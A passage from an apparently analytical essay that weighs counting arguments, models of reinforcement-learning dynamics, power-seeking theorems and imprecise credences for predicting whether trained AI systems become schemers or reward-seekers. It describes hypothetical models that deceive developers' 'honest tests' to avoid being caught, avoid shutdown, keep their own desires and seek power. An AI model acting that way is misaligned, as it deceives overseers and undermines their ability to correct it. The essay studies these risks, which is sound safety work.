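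Reductionism also wouldn't solve the developer's problem. The developer could still ask, without mentioning goals, which of the policies that fit the training record would lead the system to seek power after release. Counting policies wouldn't answer this, because the same kind of count wrongly predicts overfitting. But rejecting the count doesn't show that the dangerous policies are improbable.

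### What the count contributes

Carlsmith defends the hazy argument by analogy with a choice of restaurant. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and nothing is known about Bob's tastes. It seems reasonable to have a high credence that Bob ate Chinese food. Equal credence in each restaurant would give 0.91. Now suppose Bob recently spent an afternoon playing golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have given the wrong prediction for that afternoon, but this is hardly a reason to stop expecting that Bob ate Chinese food on Saturday.

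The analogy gives a fair reason not to dismiss an argument after one failure. But a city can support 1,000 Chinese restaurants only if many of its people eat at them, so the number of restaurants is evidence about the tastes of Bob, who lives there. The number of goals one can imagine has no similar connection to what training produces. Restaurants also come in natural units, unlike goals. Listing every dish on the Indian restaurant's menu as a separate option would not make it more likely that Bob ate there.

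In comments on the essay by Belrose and Pope, several people defended a more careful argument that weights each goal, for example by its simplicity, and then adds up the weights. The writer Zack Davis asked what the counting still contributes once the goals are weighted. In a lottery, counting works because every ticket has the same chance. Davis contrasted this with a biased coin that has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. If the possible biases are listed in steps of 0.01 and start with equal credence, the seven values from 0.57 to 0.63 end up with about 98% of the credence, although there are 101 values in total.

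One answer to Davis was that, with a finite list, counting is still part of any such calculation, because one multiplies the number of cases by the probability of each. This arithmetic is correct, and the formula N × r expresses it, but anyone who gives this answer concedes that the conclusion depends on the weights. Another answer was that the choice of weights hardly affects the conclusion, because most goals are misaligned under every reasonable measure that anyone has defined.

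If that were true, it would avoid the problem of choosing a division. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Carlsmith's arguments are meant to support. A goal can differ from what the developer wants without being a reason to scheme, as with a model that cares too much about passing tests. The claim also needs an account of which measures are reasonable. A measure that ignores everything about training would give almost no weight to image classifiers that work or assistants that follow instructions, yet developers routinely produce both. Davis pointed out that language models follow instructions in other languages even when their instruction training was in English. He also cited CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in a few per cent of training levels was enough for agents to pursue it. A measure that accounts for such results may still favour misaligned goals, but listing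 many possible misaligned goals doesn't show that it does.

The dispute resumed in May 2026 with a comparison to Bertrand's chord puzzle, in which a "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is drawn. Critics of counting arguments say the same of "a random superintelligent AI". They compare describing a complex system only by its goals to drawing the globe on a flat map. A Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and schemers may similarly look more or less common depending on which features of a system are described.

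Defenders replied that a real process produces an AI system, so nobody gets to choose the set of possible outcomes. People are only uncertain about what that set is, and friendly goals would make up a tiny share of it on almost any way of filling in the details. The critics called this a counting argument about counting arguments, because saying that almost all sets of details give a certain result again requires a way to weigh the sets. Both sides nevertheless agreed that people should study the process itself, and the defenders accepted that any final estimate would depend mostly on the details of training.

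### Networks and the functions they compute

One could start by giving equal credence to each possible setting of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This prior differs from equal credence in each function, because many settings can produce the same function.

Assigning equal credence to functions can give different probabilities from assigning equal credence to parameter settings, as a single artificial neuron shows. The neuron takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0 and 0 otherwise. If the weights w₁ and w₂ and the bias b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Twelve of them make the neuron always output 0. Only one makes it compute "and", outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1, and none makes it output 1 exactly when the inputs differ. Equal credence in each of the 16 possible functions of two such inputs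 gives "always 0" a probability of 1/16, while equal credence in each setting gives it 12/27, or 4/9.

Suppose the training data show that the output is 0 for three of the four possible inputs, and omit the case where both inputs are 1. The only functions that fit are "always 0" and "and". Equal credence in functions gives each of them 1/2, so the data give no information about the missing case. Equal credence in settings gives "always 0" a probability of 12/13. The neuron then strongly tends to generalise to "always 0", although nobody put a preference for that function into the prior.

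Something similar may help to explain why large networks don't overfit. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed that simpler functions have more parameter settings that produce them, so the overwhelming majority of functions can overfit even though only a small share of networks do.

The result of assigning equal credence to settings still depends on which settings are possible. If the neuron's weights could only be 0 or 1 and its bias only −1 or 0, then four of the settings that fit the data would compute "always 0" and one would compute "and", so the probability of "always 0" would fall from 12/13 to 4/5. But the network's software fixes the parameterisation, so the developer isn't free to choose one in the way that an observer of van Fraassen's cubes can choose between length and volume.

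Even with the parameterisation fixed, nobody can calculate what share of the settings amount to scheming. Defenders of counting arguments guess that friendly settings are a vanishingly small share of those that would make a network superintelligent. Critics reply that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse might produce one with legs, but evolution made legs common because they were useful. The share of possible settings that have a property is a poor guide to the outcome of a process that strongly favours some settings over others.

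### Motives that training rewards equally

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to study which motives training tends to produce without calculating what happens to every parameter. It treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the system does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded behaviour. To predict how strongly training will reinforce a motive, one works out what the motive would lead the system to do and how much those actions would increase the motive's influence on the released system.

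The essay's main example is a coding model whose reward is the number of test cases it passes plus a score from an automated judge. A model motivated to write correct code scores well, but below the maximum, because some test cases are faulty and the judge also rewards features unrelated to correctness. Three families of motives can lead to the maximum reward.

A reward-seeker passes the faulty tests and pleases the judge because both bring reward. A competent schemer that wants paperclips in the long term does the same because influence after release will help it make them. A mixture of narrower motives also produces this behaviour if the motives are in just the right proportions.

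Training can reinforce a motive that does not aim at a cause of reward. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If the best way to raise that number is to pass more tests, training reinforces the motive. But if the model can edit the file directly without affecting the reward used in training, the motive brings no advantage. How strongly training reinforces a motive can therefore depend on the system's abilities and access as well as what it wants.

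The three families can be divided more finely. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes a model that wants high reward in the current episode from one that wants each of its actions reinforced and one that wants to be deployed whatever its reward. Models with these different motives can behave differently. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants reward takes the offer even if it expects the developers to retrain it as a result, while a model that wants to be deployed refuses so that it isn't caught.

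Once developers run such tests and discard the models that fail, the three families no longer do equally well. A plain reward-seeker is at a disadvantage, while a schemer or a model that wants to be deployed has a reason to pass. This selection favours the motives developers intend if the tests are good, but it can favour competent schemers if the tests are poor.

When several motives still earn equal reward, which one training produces depends on other influences. The next table lists the main influences the essay considers.

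| Influence | Kind of motive it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human text, before reinforcement learning | motives already prominent in the model, possibly the intended ones | models may never try some of the behaviour that would earn more reward |
| Simplicity | reward-seeking and scheming over mixtures | one general motive may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones |
| Number of goals | scheming over reward-seeking | many different long-term goals lead to scheming |
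| Speed | mixtures over reward-seeking, and reward-seeking over scheming | habits need little reasoning, and schemers need the most |
| Disuse | reward-seeking over scheming | a schemer that only ever pursues reward in training may lose its other aims |

These influences favour different hypotheses, and nobody has measured how strong they are. Suppose a developer thinks that the number of goals favours scheming over reward-seeking by between 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1, and that speed favours reward-seeking over scheming by an amount in the same range. The combined odds could be anything from 100 to 1 in favour of scheming to 100 to 1 against it. If these were the only two hypotheses, the credence in scheming could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.99.

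Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, which is why there are so many possible schemers and also why, under program-length weighting, a schemer's goal can be simple to specify. Someone who multiplies the odds once for simplicity and once for number may therefore be counting the same fact twice. Carlsmith gives the simplicity argument little weight beyond the counting argument for this reason, and guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal.

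### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Researchers have begun to replace such guesses with equations and experiments. A simple equation from evolutionary biology, the replicator equation, describes how a trait spreads when it brings more reward than its rival. In a version with separate steps, it is

odds after training = odds before training × (1 + s)ⁿ,

where the odds compare how often a model shows the trait with how often it shows the rival, s is the trait's relative advantage in one update, and n is the number of updates. This has the same form as the rule for updating credences, with the selective advantage in place of the likelihood ratio.

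Suppose a model starts out using some trick in a small share of its responses, and training runs for 1,000 updates. The table gives invented numbers for the share of responses that use the trick at the end.

| Share before training | Advantage of 0.5% per update | Advantage of 1% per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.4% | 68% |
| 0.1% | 13% | 95% |

A developer who knows the advantage only to within a factor of two can't tell whether the trick will be rare or dominant. But the developer can try to measure both inputs, unlike the number of possible goals.

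If two traits have the same advantage, the equation implies that training does not change the odds between them. Real training may change those odds. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's starting tendencies affect what it learns.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can respond to a task in three ways. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns nothing. At the start, the model gives the first response 2% of the time, the second 1% and the third 97%. The simplest form of policy-gradient training raises the score behind each response in proportion to how often the model uses it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. The more common of the two successful responses therefore gets larger increases. Although both always earn the same reward, the first goes from twice as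 common as the second at the start to about six times as common when the two together make up half of all responses, and about 50 times as common when they make up 99%.

Comparing training to Bayesian inference can mislead. Data that fit two hypotheses equally well don't change the odds between them, but training that rewards two tendencies equally can greatly amplify whichever was already stronger. If motives are reinforced in the same way, small differences between models before reinforcement learning could largely determine which motive each ends up with.

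The variety of the training tasks also seems to matter. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts out very rare, provided that training is varied enough. The boundary for dominance is roughly a straight line when starting probability and variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold fall in starting probability requires about the same proportional increase in variety.

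The reason is how much practice each tendency gets. If 1,000 updates all come from one kind of task, a habit suited to that task gets 1,000 chances to grow, as many as a general tendency to work out what earns reward. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each special habit gets only 10 chances, while the general tendency still gets 1,000.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, turns such reasoning into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers verified it across several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues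 had earlier found that o3 became more likely to side with its grader as training went on, which fits this prediction but does not by itself show that variety was the cause.

The prediction is that varied training favours general strategies over narrow habits. Scheming is also a general strategy, since a schemer can use it on any task where reward helps it gain power. Learning that training was varied should therefore lower a developer's credence in a mixture of narrow motives, but it may barely change the odds between a reward-seeker and a schemer.

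Other experiments test which goal a system carries into new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in over 250 environments unlike those in training. They found that salient features, the ones that stand out most, drive how the agents generalise. In a case like the maze with the yellow line and the yellow gem, this would give a developer a reason to expect one generalisation over another before running the test. However, the agents were much simpler than a language model, and it is harder to say which features stand out to a model trained on much of the internet.

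### From choosing a division to modelling the training

Knowledge of this kind can end evidential symmetry. If two developers agree on how common a trait was before training and how strongly training favours it, they should agree on how common it will be afterwards, whether they divide the possibilities into four hypotheses or forty. Neither has to apply the principle of indifference, because the evidence now favours one answer. In the cube factory example, the equivalent would be learning how the machine that cuts the cubes works.

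However, a model of training also requires choices, such as what to count as one trait. If a developer treats "wants reward" as a single trait, its starting share may be larger than that of any one long-term goal. If the developer divides it, as Redwood Research does, each part starts with a smaller share. Under the replicator equation, dividing the trait doesn't change its total share when the parts have the same advantage. But where common tendencies grow faster than rare ones, the total can depend on whether training reinforces the parts together or separately in the network. In the example with three responses, two tendencies that shared a circuit would grow as one.

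*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests that a better language for describing these systems might correspond more closely to how training changes them. On that approach, the developer should treat two motives as one if training strengthens and weakens them together. Whether training does this is a matter of fact, so the choice isn't arbitrary in the way that the choice between length and volume was. The developer should also prefer one division of motives to another because it yields better predictions. This approach uses evidence to justify a division, which none of the general rules for applying indifference could do.

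An equation for how training changes the frequency of a trait works best when the trait is observable. A researcher can count how often a model cheats on a test or mentions its grader, both before and after training, and check the equation against the result. But a schemer and a reward-seeker may do both equally often. If so, the counts measure how common the behaviour is without identifying the motive behind it, and the equation needs a separate starting share for each motive. A model's written reasoning may sometimes provide a starting share, if the model reasons openly about why it wants reward. Otherwise the researcher has to guess both shares, and a researcher who guesses that they are equal, because nothing favours either, is using the principle of indifference again.

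Even good estimates may not apply to the next system. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that its predictions may be of little use if each change in an AI's motives depends on earlier changes. For example, a model that gets caught cheating a few times early in training may never discover a subtler cheat that would have earned more reward. Two training runs with the same tasks and rewards could then produce different motives because of early accidents. The developer could repeat the run many times to learn how often each observable trait appears, but this would be extremely expensive for a leading model and still would not distinguish between motives that look the same in every test.

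## What can be predicted when all goals are treated alike

A developer who can't tell which goal a system has may still be able to predict what it will do if most goals would lead it to do the same thing. Counting arguments for scheming rely on such a prediction, because one of their premises is that almost any long-term goal gives a system a reason to gain power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an instrumental goal "convergent" if it is useful for a wide range of final goals. The usual examples are survival, resources and power.

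Several researchers have tried to prove predictions of this kind from a weaker symmetry assumption than the principle of indifference. They ask what holds for every probability distribution over goals that is permutation-invariant, which means that relabelling the outcomes does not change it.

### Two outcomes against one

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The agent playing the game gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and heads for the outcome with the highest. Suppose the utilities are 10 for death, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, so the agent turns left. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the outcomes, and death gets the 10 in only two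 of them. In the other four, the agent turns right.

A permutation-invariant distribution makes these six assignments equally likely. The same is true for any other three different numbers, so the agent turns right with probability 2/3. This holds, for example, when the three utilities are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, uniform or not. Stretching the scale of the utilities doesn't change the probability either, because it leaves their order unchanged. By contrast, in the earlier example of a system's planning horizon, a change of scale moved a probability from 1/11 to 10/11.

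The Pac-Man example illustrates a theorem that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define an agent's power in a state s as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = (1 − g)/g × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent would collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s, g is the discount factor, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, which is the average value of the higher of two such rewards.

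These figures depend on the distribution. If the agent were certain to have the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare all the relabelled versions of each distribution. If the options in one state include a relabelled copy of the options in another, at least as many versions give the first state more power as give the second more. An agent that has shut down has only one option, so they conclude that in environments with the right symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

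Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to agents that are not optimal. Their version covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and leads to an outcome, provided the procedure is retargetable. A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if each setting that leads to A has n relabelled versions that lead to B, and these versions are all distinct. Then at least n times as many relabelled settings favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, n is 2. A procedure that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

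Retargetability also depends on how capable the training method is. If a training method never gets the agent out of the first room in the game Montezuma's Revenge, it can't produce an agent that seeks anything outside that room, whatever the reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable and so will produce power-seeking for most reward functions. But developers don't choose reward functions at random, so the share of reward functions that would produce power-seeking is not the probability that a developer will use one of them.

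### What every symmetric distribution implies

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general treatment. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes, and it maximises expected utility. At each position in the tree, the agent can bring about some set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over the outcomes. Tarsney calls it a random agent if its utilities, which lie between 0 and 1, come from a distribution with these properties:

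- symmetric: swapping utilities between outcomes leaves an assignment exactly as likely as before;
- regular: every region of possible assignments with a non-zero volume has a non-zero probability, so the distribution excludes no kind of goal in advance;
- almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would in effect have no goal.

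Utilities needn't be independent or uniformly distributed. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher with probability 1. Each of these conditions must hold for every distribution with the three properties.

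Tarsney then defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries, and makes this precise in four ways.

| A position gives more power than another if its lotteries … | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's lotteries and some more | strict |
| extend beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | absolute |
| include all of the other's lotteries and some more, after a relabelling of outcomes | weak |
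| extend beyond the other's lotteries in every direction, after a relabelling | strict |

The absolute result holds because an agent that can adjust the probabilities slightly in any direction can always move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. The weak result is weak because extra options can be useless. Suppose one position gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a second offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second position has more power after a relabelling, but an agent chooses the first whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, which is exactly half the time.

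These results cover the familiar examples of survival, information and power. If a surviving agent could do nothing and get whatever would have followed its death, survival gives it at least as many lotteries as death. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. An agent that would gain by having more power may give something up or take a risk to get it.

But real choices usually close some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent. Suppose there are four outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with the others at 1/6 each.

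| Kind of agent | Expected utility of eliminating an outcome | Expected utility of raising an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, three worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Distributions that meet all three conditions can be arbitrarily close to either kind. The probability that a random agent eliminates an outcome can therefore be almost 1 or almost 0, and symmetry gives no reason to prefer either value.

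The same problem arises when gaining power is risky. Suppose an agent can have outcome c for certain, or accept a 10% risk of d for a 90% chance of choosing between a and b. If almost all random agents are hard to please, the probability that one takes the risk is about 3/4. If almost all are easy to please, and tiny differences in utility break ties, the probability is about 1/2. To predict how often systems would run risks for power, a developer needs to know what kind of goals they tend to have.

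Tarsney thinks the positive results are most useful if an AI system could get nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very serious downsides. The results predict much less in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

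### Randomly selected desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* starts from stronger assumptions about a superintelligent agent called Sia. Sia's desires assign a number to each world, or complete way things could turn out. The expected number is the same for every world, and each number is as likely to be a given amount above this average as below it. The numbers are independent, so learning how much Sia wants some worlds doesn't help predict how much Sia wants the others.

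So in any single choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. Symmetry under relabelling alone does not guarantee this. Suppose an agent can choose between one prize for certain and a coin flip between two others. If exactly one of the three prizes is worthless to the agent and the other two are equally good, it takes the certain prize with probability 2/3. If only one prize is worth anything to it, it chooses the coin flip with probability 2/3. Gallow's condition that the numbers are symmetric around their average excludes both cases.

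With more acts, or with choices that lead to further choices, Gallow finds three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. This result assumes that the utilities of the worlds all follow the same bell curve. The spread of Sia's possible expected utilities for an act is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of the worlds it could lead to. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.71 for one that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability. An act with a wider spread is more often the best available and more often the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, the chances that Sia chooses each are 38%, 33% and 29%.

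Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can keep them and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that makes it certain to choose a. Even if Sia cares whether its desires change, it can reach two worlds by keeping them and only one by changing them. Gallow concludes that it keeps them more than half the time. If the numbers for the three worlds all have the same distribution, the probability that Sia keeps its desires is 2/3, as in the Pac-Man example.

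The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for five days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first day's prize is its favourite with probability 1/5, so it waits with probability 4/5.

None of these biases is simply a bias towards survival or power. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with stopping, so if Sia chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support the claim that a superintelligent machine would probably cause a catastrophe.

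Readers of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* questioned whether its results about single choices apply to power. Power is useful for what an agent does later, and although any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferable, most of the best plans could still begin in the same way. For example, an agent with almost any goal might first improve its technology if it could, then use it to pursue that goal. Gallow replied that such a case involves two opposing biases. More plans begin with gaining power, but their results may be less predictable, and Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger.

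Another objection was that people should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly, so it is unrealistic to assume that their utilities are independent. In the Pac-Man example, suppose the utilities follow bell curves, and the utilities of the cherry and the apple have a correlation of 0.9, while death's is independent of both. The probability of turning right then falls from 2/3 to about 0.55, because an agent that dislikes one fruit will probably dislike the other too, and so gains little from having a choice. If the two fruits always had equal utility, the probability would be 1/2.

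Dropping the independence assumption isn't enough to answer this objection. Tarsney's symmetry condition allows the utilities of outcomes to be related, but every pair must be related in the same way. If the cherry resembles the apple more than death, relabelling the outcomes changes the distribution. A developer who knows which outcomes are alike therefore has a reason not to treat all relabelled goals as equally likely. One reader concluded that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one the actual training procedure produces.

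### From useful power to catastrophe

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that power would help to achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue it. The third and strongest is that they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad to achieve many goals, and Thorstad works for a salary, but would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught. An agent with several goals may be unwilling to sacrifice some of them to gain power.

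Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not establish the strongest claim. Avoiding shutdown would make an agent harder to stop if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but it isn't itself an attempt to disempower anyone. One agent can also gain power without another losing any. In an example of Tarsney's, friends order a pizza together, and each would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the order.

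A second criticism concerns how the theorem counts states. Suppose someone replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, and in which it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most relabelled reward functions favour entering it. This would imply that developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland.

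One could reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are nearly the same and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the way of counting that produced the original result. A defender could answer that, unlike Dreamland's states, the states open to a surviving agent differ in ways that matter to many goals. This is plausible, but it relies on a claim about which differences agents tend to care about, and the theorem was supposed not to depend on such claims.

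Thorstad also doubts that relabelled goals show what an agent might easily have wanted. A person who helps an old woman across the street could also have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Most ways of swapping the values of these four acts would make a crime the best choice, but it doesn't follow that the person was lucky not to become a criminal. Listing more possible crimes would not make the person more likely to commit one.

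This criticism is strong against using relabelling to predict trained systems, since training is meant to make some goals more likely than others. But it does not show that training succeeds. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer quickly, and it refused. The refusal is evidence that the model understands what people want, but a scheming model would also refuse.

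### Which outcomes to relabel

Dreamland is an example of a general problem. A distribution is permutation-invariant only relative to a list of outcomes, so merging or splitting outcomes can change the probabilities it implies. For example, if an agent can reach any of k outcomes by turning right and any of m others by turning left, the probability that it turns right is k/(k + m), provided there are no ties.

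| List of outcomes in Pac-Man | Probability of turning right |
|---|---|
| Cherry, apple, death | 2/3 |
| Fruit, death | 1/2 |
| Cherry, apple, eight ways of being dead | 1/5 |
| Fifty ways of reaching each fruit, death | 100/101 |

These answers conflict for the same reason that equal credences over different partitions do. In this example, the method avoids choosing a scale for utilities, but it still requires choosing the outcomes.

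If the list of outcomes is detailed enough to include everything an agent could care about, a random agent is no more likely to turn right than left. This is because an agent could care about which buttons it presses, so each sequence of presses counts as a separate outcome. Suppose the game lasts for ten presses of one of four buttons, and the buttons can still be pressed after Pac-Man dies, although they have no effect. Each possible first press is then the start of the same number of complete sequences, 4⁹ or 262,144.

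Even Tarsney's results about inclusion depend on which outcomes are listed as distinct. Suppose one position offers a or b, and another offers only a. An agent that cares only about getting a or b never does worse with the first position, and a random agent chooses it with probability 3/4 if it breaks ties at random. But if getting a after turning down b is a different outcome from getting a with no alternative, the first position no longer includes everything the second offers. There are then three outcomes, and the probability falls to 2/3. Gallow thinks it makes most sense to use these finer outcomes when modelling decisions, because a real agent could care about how it gets something as well as what it gets.

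In Montezuma's Revenge, changing what is relabelled can reverse the prediction. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that can start by going up, down, left or right or by jumping, and that will die unless it goes down. If the agent cares about its first action, four of the five actions it might favour lead to its death, so if we relabel the actions, we should predict that it will probably die. If it cares about where it ends up and we relabel the final outcomes, we should expect that it will probably go down and survive. Turner and Tadepalli regard goals about actions as less worrying but also less useful in practice. This gives developers a reason to expect goals about outcomes, but the reason is based on what they want AI systems to do, not on symmetry.

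### Predicting conduct without knowing the goal

Even if everyone agreed on the list of outcomes, these results would give only the probability of an action, not of a particular goal. An agent that turns right in Pac-Man probably doesn't want to die, but the turn gives no reason to think it wants the cherry rather than the apple. In general, the more goals that would lead to an action, the less that action reveals about the system's goal.

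For a decision about release, the developer mainly needs a prediction of conduct. But the results apply to random agents, and the developer does not know whether the model is one. Let q be the credence that the model's goals are as good as random, let s be the probability that such a model would seek power, and let r be the probability that any other model would. Then

credence that the model will seek power = q × s + (1 − q) × r.

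Suppose s is 0.9 and r is 0.01. The credence is then about 0.02 if q is 0.01 and about 0.46 if q is 0.5. With a suitable list of outcomes, a theorem about power may help to estimate s, but it can't be used to estimate q. A developer who sets q at 0.5 because nothing favours either answer is relying on the principle of indifference again.

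## Replacing one number with a set of credences

A developer with no grounds for any particular credence in scheming could decline to choose one. Philosophers who allow this usually represent the developer's beliefs with a credal set, a set of probability functions that each give every hypothesis a credence and obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions and together represent one person's beliefs.

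When evidence arrives, the developer updates each function separately by the usual rule. Suppose three functions in a set give credences of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 to scheming, and the model passes the harder test from the earlier example, a result with a likelihood ratio of one third. The credences fall to about 0.04, 0.1 and 0.25. On the standard view, which Vallinder describes, a person is definitely more confident in one claim than in another only if every function in the set gives the first claim more credence, and if the functions disagree, there is no fact about which claim the person finds more likely.

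Most discussions use sets that cover a continuous range, such as all credences from 0.1 to 0.9. The range only summarises the set. If intended and unintended values both have a range of 0.1 to 0.9, you can't tell from the ranges that every credence function giving one of them 0.9 gives the other 0.1.

### What a range can express

Suppose one developer knows that a quarter of the models trained in a certain way turned out to be schemers. Another has no such data, lists four hypotheses, including scheming, and applies the principle of indifference. Both have a credence of 0.25 in scheming, though the first has far more evidence. With credal sets, the first developer can have a credence of exactly 0.25 and the second a wide range. A defender of exact credences can reply that the difference already shows in how the two would respond to new evidence, since one more scheming model would barely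 change the first developer's estimate for the next model. This reply is fair, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not explain why someone might prefer to bet on the better-understood case.

Ranges also suit hypotheses whose support seems incomparable rather than equal. If the credence in unintended values is exactly 0.5, evidence favouring intended values by 1.1 to 1 lowers it to about 0.48 and breaks the tie. The same evidence would shift a range of 0.1 to 0.9 to about 0.09 to 0.89, which still includes credences above and below 0.5, so neither hypothesis would be more likely across the whole range.

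### Equal treatment without equal numbers

Joyce's proposal that equal treatment can mean equal ranges follows from a symmetry principle. As Rinard states it, the principle applies when a person has no more reason to believe any one cell of a partition than any other. If the person's set of credence functions contains some function, it must then also contain every function that results from shuffling that function's credences among the cells.

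For example, suppose the set contains a function that assigns 0.7 to intended values and 0.1 each to reward-seeking, scheming and a mixture of narrower motives. The set must then also contain three more functions, each assigning 0.7 to a different one of the other hypotheses and 0.1 to the rest. Each hypothesis then has the same two possible credences, 0.1 and 0.7, even though no function in the set assigns all four the same credence.

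Using a set of credences seemed to solve the partition problem, because the same range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, might apply to every cell of both the two-way division ("intended" or "not intended") and the four-way one. Joyce and the philosopher Brian Weatherson at first recommended the whole range from 0 to 1, and Joyce later considered narrower ones. If a narrower range had worked, that would have been a strong reason to prefer credal sets to single credence functions.

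Rinard used the cube factory to prove that no narrower range works, and the proof carries over to an AI model's values. For simplicity, suppose the developer has ruled out mixtures, so the model has the intended values, is a reward-seeker or is a schemer. Suppose also that the same range, from c to d with c above 0, applies to "intended" and "not intended", and to each of the three hypotheses.

1. Some function gives "intended" the highest credence, d. It gives "not intended" 1 − d, which can't be less than c, so d is at most 1 − c.
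2. Some function gives "intended" the lowest credence, c. It gives "not intended" 1 − c, which can't be more than d. Together with the first step, this means that d = 1 − c.
3. The function that gives "intended" d therefore leaves only c for reward-seeking and scheming together. But it must give each of them at least c, which requires 2c. This is impossible if c is above 0.

With a range of 0.1 to 0.9, for instance, a function that gives intended values 0.9 leaves 0.1 for the other two hypotheses, which must each get at least 0.1. Excluding the endpoints doesn't help, because a function that comes close enough to d leads to the same contradiction. Leaving gaps in the range doesn't help either. If 1/3 and 1/2 were the only permitted credences, a function that gave intended values 1/2 would leave 1/2 for the other two hypotheses, which would together require at least 2/3.

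Only a range from 0 to 1, called a vacuous credence, avoids the problem, because c is then 0. Rinard concludes only that the partition problem is as hard for credal sets as for single functions, and so gives no reason to prefer one over the other, not that people should give up credal sets.

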